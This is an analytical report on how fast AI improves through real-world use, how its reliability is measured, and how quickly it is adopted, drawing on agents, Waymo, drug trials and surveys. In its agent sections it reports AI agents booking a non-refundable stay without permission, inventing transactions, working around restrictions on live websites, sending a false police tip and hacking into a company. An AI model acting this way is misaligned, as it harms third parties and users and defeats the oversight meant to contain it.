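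A company could also record how its staff work and train an AI system on the recordings, so that the system's mistakes during training harm nobody. But recordings show what people did, often without showing why. They also cover only the situations the staff got into. If an AI bookkeeper makes a wrong entry that no human would make, the recordings may contain no example of how to correct it.

Conversations with chatbots are a larger source of data. The AI Futures Project noted in 2025 that ChatGPT had a few hundred million conversations a day, and asked how data-efficient a model would have to be to learn something useful from them. Many of these conversations end before the outcome is known. A person who asks how to settle a dispute with a landlord may never come back to say whether the advice worked.

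AI agents get better feedback because they carry out the task themselves, and they now have many users. Meta released a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters investigation, reports that Muse has been downloaded more than 10 million times and that about a quarter of the people who set up an account return each day. If every download led to an account and each returning user gave Muse one errand a day, it would attempt 10 million errands in four days, which is as many real examples as Cotra's lawyer would need without help from games.

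Narayanan is right that this is learning by doing and depends on adoption, but it can be quick when millions of people adopt a product within weeks. The number of examples is then no longer the main limit for everyday errands, though it may still be a limit for jobs that few people give to an agent.

Data rules also affect what AI can learn about real work. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* reports that Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to improve its models unless they turn the setting off. OpenAI may use activity from personal accounts of its rival agent, Dots, depending on the user's settings, but by default it does not train on business customers' data. Developers may therefore learn how people order groceries long before they learn how a company handles its suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of obstacle, and a more capable model would not remove it.

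### Measuring the gap between capability and reliability

In 2025 Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. Cotra asked what he would think of an agent that shopped or planned weddings reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell. He said that would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

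His group at Princeton then set out to measure reliability separately from capability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of data and asked the models how confident they were.

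One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, the task scores:

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Imagine two agents that each complete 60% of their work. One always succeeds at the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance at every task, so its consistency is 0.04. An office could use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do, but somebody would have to check all of the second agent's work.

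Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability in models released over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Rewording an instruction still caused many models to make mistakes. However, recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their average success rate.

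One objection is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. The formula supports this up to a point, since an agent with a 95% chance of success on every task would score 0.81. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring perfect consistency, but reply that models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep moving to harder ones. This is a good reason to measure reliability now, but it doesn't show how long the gap will last. Later models have already overtaken the newest ones in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

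Cotra blamed the gap partly on AI's failure to notice its own mistakes, and some evidence supports her. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failed freelance projects to agents that couldn't check their own work. But this ability did not improve steadily as models became more capable. Rabanser and colleagues found that models had generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent ones had become worse.

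How much unreliability slows adoption depends on whether a person checks the work. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants that were still unreliable, because a person reviews the code before using it. The same error rate would be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds unsupervised. Supervision also makes practice less risky, since a mistake that someone catches does little harm. In the formula for rounds of practice, supervision raises the number of mistakes people will tolerate. An AI system can therefore get a lot of real experience before anyone trusts it to work alone.

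### Do Muse and Dots pass the assistant test?

Cotra also asked Narayanan whether it would change his mind if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said it would "definitely be a big shift". He listed obstacles that had held agents back since GPT-4, including unreliability, missing context, cost and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or an email. He said he would significantly change his assessment if all these obstacles were overcome within a year or two, even for one application.

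Muse came out 17 months later, and OpenAI released Dots three weeks after that. Both run on their own computers in the cloud, keep working after the user leaves, and connect to services such as email and calendars.

At launch, PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* reported that Muse struggled with three basic errands because of problems with logins, app connections and a failed checkout, rather than the AI's reasoning. Later tests went better. In The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, a reporter used two agents, Muse and Dots, for two weeks. Muse answered eight job advertisements for a nanny and got two replies within an hour. Dots failed at that task because of browser glitches, but after repeated attempts it booked a table at a 12-seat restaurant that the reporter had never managed to get into. Both agents persuaded a shop to match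 a lower price for tyres.

Other reviewers were also impressed. The Week's *Muse* describes one who had Muse phone a dental insurer, answer a security question and wait on hold. Xataka's *Pedir las cosas antes de dormir y encontrarlas hechas al despertar* reports a very high success rate for Dots after almost a week. Exame's *Uma semana com os dots* (2026) found Dots very helpful for clearing an inbox. Dots also built a calendar, but the reporter had to check its dates, times and events before using it for work.

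Reviews like these show that people want to use the agents, but a reviewer who tries five errands once each can't tell how often the agents fail. *ShellBench* (2026) gives a better measure of that. It sets 100 everyday tasks among realistic files and messages, including outdated information and phishing attempts, and graders check both safety and correctness. Its designers drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents and ran each task three times, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

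OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots at its launch, scored highest, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Across all models, agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. In one task, they overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. The models were still inconsistent, as Rabanser and colleagues had found older models to be.

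*ShellBench* did not test Muse or Dots in their own software, so the finished products may do better or worse than the reported scores. The difference could be large, since one Meta model scored 56% in one software environment and 38.1% in another.

Meta employees have described some of the ways Muse fails in use. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen of their internal posts, The Straits Times reports. Muse had told people about transactions that never happened, and in one case it booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. It also sent an employee bank balances that were not his. Reuters could not establish whether these were another customer's or invented. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said it had already fixed many of them. Two dozen complaints among millions of users don't show how often Muse fails, but some of these failures were expensive or alarming.

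The test as Cotra worded it has probably been met, at least for people who don't mind supervising an assistant. Millions of people downloaded Muse within weeks, and its basic version is free, so cost is no longer a serious obstacle. The test has not been met under Narayanan's stricter condition that all the obstacles fall. Engadget notes that both agents still need supervision and both companies warn of mistakes. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* advises users to set strict limits, and its columnist made the final click herself when she used Dots to cancel her subscriptions.

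Even this partial success counts against the version of the learning argument that predicts the slowest progress. Agents went from barely usable to popular in less than two years, and for most of that time they had no mass market to practise in. They did get some practice with enthusiasts, who the Hindustan Times columnist recalls buying Mac Minis in large numbers earlier in 2026 to run agents at home. The AI Futures Project expects bold users like these to set the pace.

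Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop, a different kind of obstacle that an agent can't overcome by learning more.

### When practice harms other people

Practice in the field can harm people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

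Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, and the false tip ended up marked as spam. But the incident took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The delay also hinders learning from use, because a developer can't correct a mistake it hasn't noticed. Here the harm fell on strangers who couldn't easily tell where the tip came from.

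OpenAI had similar trouble. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI's agents gained internet access over the summer and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay reliably enough within its assigned tasks and permissions.

After its investigation, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This illustrates the third premise of the learning argument, since mistakes on real websites had consequences that led the company to stop practising there. But the suspension did not cover the agents that millions of customers use on the live web, and OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. Incidents of this size seem to delay developers by weeks or months. A more harmful one could lead governments to restrict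 practice for much longer.

Without access to the live internet, Anthropic has to test its agents on copies of websites or invented ones. How much this slows the company down depends on how well skill and good behaviour in a simulation carry over to the real web. If they carry over poorly, the agents will make some of their first serious mistakes while customers are using them.

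## How much real-world testing is needed before AI is trusted?

Even if an AI system has nothing left to learn, developers still have to show that it fails rarely enough for people to rely on it. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from self-driving cars and medicine, because mistakes in both fields can kill and researchers have counted them carefully.

### 275 million miles without a death

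In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

Suppose a driverless fleet covers 10 million miles and nobody dies. Human drivers cover that distance without a death about 90% of the time, so the clean record reveals almost nothing. If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is no higher than r, the fleet has to drive far enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

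n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The same formula applies to other rare failures. To be 95% confident that a research tool makes up a precedent in fewer than one in a thousand answers, a law firm has to check about 3,000 answers and find no made-up precedents.

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. That fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take about 12.5 years to reach 275 million. A fleet ten times larger would take 15 months, and Kalra (2016) calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would take six weeks. No sensible regulator would let 10,000 unproven cars onto the road at once, but a fleet can grow as its record improves. A fleet that started with 100 cars and doubled every six months would reach the target in about 2.3 years.

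All these figures apply only if nobody dies during testing. If one person dies, the fleet needs to drive about 435 million miles to reach the same confidence, and if two die, about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to answer harder questions.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
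| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Small improvements take the most miles to detect. If a car were 80% safer than human drivers, a test of 578 million miles would have about an 87% chance of showing that it is safer. That is about a twentieth of the distance needed for a car that is 20% safer. Researchers look at injuries first because they are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them accumulates about 70 times as fast.

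Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe before release by test-driving alone. They recommended other methods, including simulation and pilot studies, along with rules that change as evidence comes in. The industry has since taken roughly this approach.

### Waymo's record

In 2009, Google started the self-driving project that became Waymo. By 2015 its test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained person ready to take over, and had been in 11 crashes. That was too little driving to compare injuries with those caused by human drivers. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

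In February 2023, Waymo (2023) described its first million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, which included two collisions serious enough to report to the police. The number of miles then grew quickly.

| By | Miles without a human driver |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

Waymo reached its first million miles about 14 years after the project began. At its average pace between January 2025 and June 2026, it would cover 275 million miles in 22 months.

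Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers at 7.1 million miles. They found 80% fewer crashes per mile with a reported injury, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. Waymo (2023) had announced an 85% reduction in injury crashes. A second peer-reviewed comparison, at 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

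The figures to June 2026 are similar. Waymo had roughly 183 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the 1,024 or so expected from average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. Rear-end crashes with an injury were only 48% lower, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

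The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, has independently checked some of this. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. It reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven relatively little there.

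To make the comparison fair, the IIHS researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they kept across all companies met that standard. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because its competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so the case for trusting driverless cars applies only to Waymo's.

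Several things could make Waymo's cars look safer in this comparison than they are. The figure for human drivers includes unreported injury crashes, estimated at about a third of the total. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo's cars also often drive empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which one deployed also fell, by 82%.

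Waymo has shown that its cars are safer than the average human driver on surface streets in five metropolitan areas with little snow. That average includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo has shown much less about how its cars perform on motorways or icy roads, or how they compare with a sober, attentive driver.

Waymo's total is now very close to 275 million miles, but it has not passed the test for deaths, which requires a record with none, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. The first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, when a human driver ran into stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane,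 according to police in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither death seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but a fair count has to include both deaths because human statistics also include drivers who did nothing wrong. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths separately.

### What simulation contributed

Waymo has done most of its driving in simulation. By October 2018 it had simulated nearly 7 billion miles and was adding 10 million a day, about as many as its cars had driven on public roads in total (Waymo, 2018). Engineers could recreate an encounter from the road and then make it harder.

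Simulators have improved a lot since then. If engineers replay recorded traffic, the other cars don't react to the Waymo. In closed-loop simulation they do, so Waymo's software can learn what happens when the car brakes or swerves. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a generative model that produces the camera and laser images a car would receive in an emergency, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way (Waymo, 2026). Waymo can now practise thousands of times for an event that its cars may meet once in a million miles.

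Simulation can therefore replace much of the learning from use. It is a weaker replacement for safety evidence because, however many miles it covers, it will not include dangers that its designers have not thought of and their data do not contain. Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin emerged on real streets, where its cars illegally passed stopped buses several times during the 2025–26 school year. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes one case in which a Waymo stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker to check whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, though nobody was hurt. A simulation that tested only the software would have missed this mistake because a person made it.

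Simulation can still produce useful evidence about deaths. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the cars would prevent many of the deaths human drivers cause, but the simulations can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

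Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) concludes that nothing can substitute for driving without a human in the car. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that this conclusion suits Waymo, which has done the most such driving. Tesla, Wayve and others are building single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering, and Axios thinks advances in AI could still give them a faster route. Their networks may well learn to drive in far fewer miles than Waymo needed, but the companies would need just as many miles as anyone else to prove that their cars kill no more people than human drivers do.

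*In the Driver's Seat*, a 2026 study of testing at several companies, found that engineers still struggle to decide how safe is safe enough. It reports no generally effective way of setting the standard, and one participant thought it might take ethical and legal judgement as well as engineering. Waiting for a higher standard can also cause harm. RAND researchers found through modelling that releasing self-driving cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

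One bad crash can also matter more than a good average safety record. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

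### Have new cities become quicker?

Waymo opened in four cities between 2020 and 2024, then added ten more in less than two years, reaching 14 by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It also moves through the stages of a launch faster. In early July 2026 it was about to begin driverless trips for employees in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (CleanTechnica, 2026). Two months later it was accepting members of the public in three of those cities, and in mid-October it opened San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app.

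Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the company tests its cars in a new city. Waymo compares their performance with an established baseline, looks for anything unusual about local driving, and adjusts the software where necessary. It says it finds fewer local differences with each new city, as one would expect if the cars have learned to drive in general and not just in Phoenix.

A single new city provides little data, however. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 without a crash that caused serious injury. Average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of driving that far without one, so the Atlanta record alone doesn't prove much. People there are relying mostly on evidence from Phoenix and California. Because that evidence carries over, expanding to a new city can take months rather than years, though it would help less in a city with heavy snow.

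Getting permission to operate now causes some of the longest waits. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Waymo hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028. New services can also cover small areas, such as the 24 square miles served in Las Vegas in October 2026.

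The history of self-driving cars therefore supports both sides of the argument about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it took over two decades to go from early research to a service in a few cities, and that safety was a large part of the reason. But developers spent most of that time learning how to make the cars drive, and for much of it the AI was primitive. Once the cars could drive, Waymo collected strong evidence about injuries within about three years, while carrying paying passengers.

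### Evidence that takes years to appear

A thousand cars can collect as many miles in one year as a single car could in a thousand years. Medical evidence often can't be collected this way. If doctors want to know whether a treatment helps people survive for five years, they have to wait five years, however many patients take part:

length of trial = patients needed / patients recruited per month + follow-up time

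Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients, and each of 20 hospitals recruits one a month. Recruitment takes 50 months and follow-up takes another 60, so the trial lasts just over nine years. With 200 hospitals, recruitment takes five months and the trial lasts about five and a half years. Adding more hospitals can save at most another five months.

Trials can be very fast when the outcome appears quickly. In March 2020 British researchers started RECOVERY, a trial of several treatments for patients in hospital with Covid-19. By mid-June they knew that dexamethasone, a steroid, saved lives among the most seriously ill. More than 170 hospitals took part, and the researchers only had to count deaths within 28 days.

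### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

Rentosertib is one of the best tests so far of how much time AI can save in developing a drug. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis.

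Insilico began the search in 2019 and needed about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule worth developing. It says this stage normally takes two and a half to four years. The molecule then went through safety studies in animals and healthy volunteers. In 2023 the company began a Phase 2a trial, an early test in patients.

Xu and colleagues reported the results in Nature Medicine in 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial was mainly a check on safety, and side effects were broadly similar across the groups, although some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. They also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by 20 in the placebo group. That is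 promising for a disease in which the lungs normally only get worse, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped.

On 9 September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test regulators usually want before approval. The company says this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

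If so, rentosertib will reach patients in 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the search began. By Insilico's own comparison, AI saved one to two and a half years. Even instantaneous discovery would have saved only another year and a half, as the speed-up formula implies. AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a higher success rate would bring more treatments without shortening any trial. One promising drug is not enough evidence that AI can raise that rate.

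### Which parts of a trial could be shorter?

Part of the wait comes from gaps between tr
ial phases rather than from observing patients. Insilico announced its first Phase 2a results in November 2024, and nearly two years passed before a patient entered Phase 3. Researchers can shorten such gaps by planning both phases as a single trial that expands if the early results are good. They can also test several drugs against one shared control group, as RECOVERY did with patients receiving usual care, so that each new drug needs fewer patients and no new network of hospitals.

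Trials would save more time by measuring something that changes sooner. In lung fibrosis, trials already track breathing capacity over about a year instead of waiting to see who survives. For multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted unanimously in 2024 to accept a sensitive test for leftover cancer cells as grounds for early approval. Doctors can do this test within months, while showing that a drug extends patients' lives may take many years. AI might find more markers like this by searching patient records for changes that predict later outcomes.

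Someone still has to prove that a marker predicts what patients care about, because a plausible one can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In a randomised trial, two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

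A new marker therefore needs its own slow trials before it can speed up later ones. This is a reason to expect AI to shorten drug development eventually, but also to doubt that it will do so for most diseases within five years of a breakthrough in AI capability.

### When the developer's own tests mislead

Medical AI can be much quicker to test than a drug because hospitals already have records of what happened to past patients. In a 2021 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan used such records to test the sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a reason for slow adoption. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, had developed the tool, and hundreds of American hospitals were using it.

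The researchers applied the tool to 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert level they studied, it missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

They also used a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

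Part of the difference came from how each side defined the start of sepsis. The tool also factored in whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which often means the doctor already suspects an infection. A tool can score well this way without providing new information. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

The Michigan study covered less than a year of hospital stays, so gathering the evidence did not require decades. But hospitals adopted the tool before anyone outside Epic had published a large test of it. Epic later revised the tool, so these figures are for the old version.

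### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

An AI tool's accuracy on old records doesn't show whether patients do better when doctors use it. Researchers need a trial to find that out. In Sweden's MASAI trial, among the largest for medical AI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the highest-risk scans, and one read the rest.

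The researchers could report some results early. By 2023 they knew that AI cut the number of readings by 44%. In 2025 they reported that radiologists using AI had found 338 cancers, 29% more than the 262 found in the standard group.

Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore focused on how many women were found to have cancer between one screening and the next, because these cancers are often aggressive and some are cases that the radiologists missed. This required following every woman for two years. In January 2026 they reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that AI was no worse.

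The trial took almost five years from the first scan to the main result. More hospitals could have shortened the 20 months of recruitment, but not the two years of follow-up. The trial still doesn't show whether AI-supported screening saves lives, which would take much longer to learn.

By the time the final results came out, the software in the trial was several years old. This is a growing problem for AI because a developer may replace a model several times before one trial ends. Patients will always get old software if every version needs its own five-year trial, but if evidence carries over between versions, someone has to be sure that the update didn't make anything worse. Waymo combines crash data from all its software versions, partly because each version alone has too few miles to draw conclusions from. The FDA lets makers of medical AI agree with it in advance on certain changes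 and how to test them, so that they don't have to apply again each time. Both are reasonable compromises, but neither would work well for a new model that behaves very differently from the last.

### Required testing is partly a choice

A survival trial has to run long enough to measure how long patients live, but whether to require one is a policy choice. In the United States, makers of many medical devices have to show only that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new trial in patients. Most of the more than 1,200 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by mid-2025 took this route. Similar products can also face different requirements. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis tool without any FDA authorisation, while another company's AI sepsis test was authorised in 2024 after an FDA review.

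Legal deadlines for testing AI can slip, as they have in the European Union. Its AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to test their accuracy and document the results before selling them. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, it moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The technical standards developers were supposed to follow were not ready in time.

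This part of the law will not slow the sale of AI hiring tools in Europe until at least 16 months later than planned. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply. But forecasts that regulation will slow change assume that governments will keep such requirements in place.

Many consequential uses of AI never face a demand for safety evidence, including doctors' informal use of ChatGPT and updates to chatbots such as Grok, so testing doesn't delay their adoption and people discover the failures afterwards. The experience with the sepsis tool suggests that buyers won't reliably insist on evidence, even in hospitals, where caution is supposed to be normal. This is a strong objection to using drugs and cars as models for the whole economy, because they show how long it takes to prove that AI is safe when someone has the power to block it.

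Even where firms insist on proof, getting it may not take long. A company that answers 10,000 customer enquiries a day could collect 3,000 checked answers, the number in the law firm example, within hours if it had enough people to check them. Testing takes longer when failures are rare and disastrous, as with fatal crashes, or when the outcome takes years to appear, as with cancer.

Some decisions produce almost no evidence however long people wait. If an AI tool rejects a job applicant, the employer never learns how well that person would have done the job. To find out, the employer would have to hire some applicants the tool rejected and compare their work with that of the people it approved. Few employers are likely to do this unless someone makes them.

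## How quickly people and firms are taking up AI

Where nobody demands safety evidence, people can take up AI as fast as they like, so surveys of its use are evidence about which side is right about speed. Both sides cite these surveys, sometimes the same one. People who expect rapid change point to how many Americans use AI, while those who expect gradual change point to how little of the working week involves it.

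### The survey of August 2024

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Almost 40% used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Among those with jobs, 28% used it at work, 24% had done so in the past week and 11% did so every working day. The paper estimates that generative AI was assisting between 0.5% and 3.5% of all US working hours, based on how often and how long people said they used it.

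These figures are consistent. In a typical firm with 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, 28 people would use AI, but it would help with only 20 to 140 of the firm's 4,000 weekly hours of work. That is between 43 minutes and 5 hours a week per user, on average.

The share of hours also limits the economic effect. Bick and colleagues took the median gain from five randomised studies, 25%, and multiplied it by the hours:

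0.5% × 25% = 0.125%, and 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

If gains from small experiments carry over to ordinary work, AI would have raised output per hour by between 0.125% and just under 1%. The economists themselves advise caution about that assumption.

Surveys of AI adoption measure at least five different things: access, any use, daily use, hours of use, and whether a company has reorganised its work. Staff have access once their company buys them AI licences, and an employee who tries the tool once a month counts as a user. Hours of use measure how much of the work involves AI. A company can have all four without reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on hours of use, which the AI Futures Project considers a poor measure of AI's influence.

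Later publications have raised both estimates from August 2024. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the same economists and a co-author, estimates that 45% of adults and 33% of workers used AI that month. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that AI assisted 1% to 7% of working hours in late 2024, double the earlier range of 0.5% to 3.5%. Growth in use can't explain much of the difference, because the share of workers using AI did not rise between August and late 2024. The earlier range therefore probably understates how much people used AI even in 2024.

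### Has AI spread faster than the personal computer?

The economists also compared AI with two earlier technologies, measuring each from its first mass-market product. Generative AI had reached 39.5% of adults about two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The internet had reached 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and personal computers had reached 20% three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981.

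Narayanan and Kapoor objected in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this comparison ignores cost and hours of use. A personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars in the early 1980s, whereas anyone with a browser can use ChatGPT for free. If 20 office workers each use a computer for five hours a day and 40 people each use a chatbot for 15 minutes, the computers account for ten times as many hours. Measured by hours of use, they argued, AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC.

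The point about cost explains why AI spread faster but doesn't refute that it did, and AI's low price is a reason to expect its spread to continue. The point about hours is a stronger objection, because nobody seems to have good figures for how long people spent at their computers in 1984. Without them, it is impossible to say which technology was ahead on that measure.

The result for workplaces has also changed as the economists revised their data. In 2024 they found similar adoption rates at work for AI and the PC. A later draft described AI's spread there as equally fast, and the journal version describes it as faster. Every version has found that AI spread faster than the PC among the whole population, but AI's lead at work is small enough to depend on how one measures it.

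### The newest figures

The same economists run a quarterly tracker. Its results appear in a database kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, under *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), and in *Does generative AI save time at work?* on The FRED Blog. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the polling company Gallup, covers daily use and changes in how organisations work. For firms, the main source is a Census Bureau survey, whose latest result TechInformed reports. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, includes an estimate of how many people work at firms that use AI.

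| What the survey counts | Latest US figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% (November 2025) | Allen |
| Firms that use AI | just over 21% (second quarter of 2026) | TechInformed |
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 62% (May 2026) | Equitable Growth |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% (second quarter of 2026) | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39% (second quarter of 2026) | The FRED Blog |
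| Workers who use AI daily | 16% (August 2026) | Gallup |
| Working hours that AI assists | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) | The FRED Blog |
| Working hours that AI saves | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) | The FRED Blog |
| Workers who strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organisation works | 14% of those whose employer has introduced AI (May 2026) | Gallup |

About half of employees told Gallup that their organisation had introduced AI, so the 14% in the last row comes to roughly 7% of all employees. People can cite the 78% figure to argue that AI is everywhere, or the 7% figure to argue that it has hardly begun.

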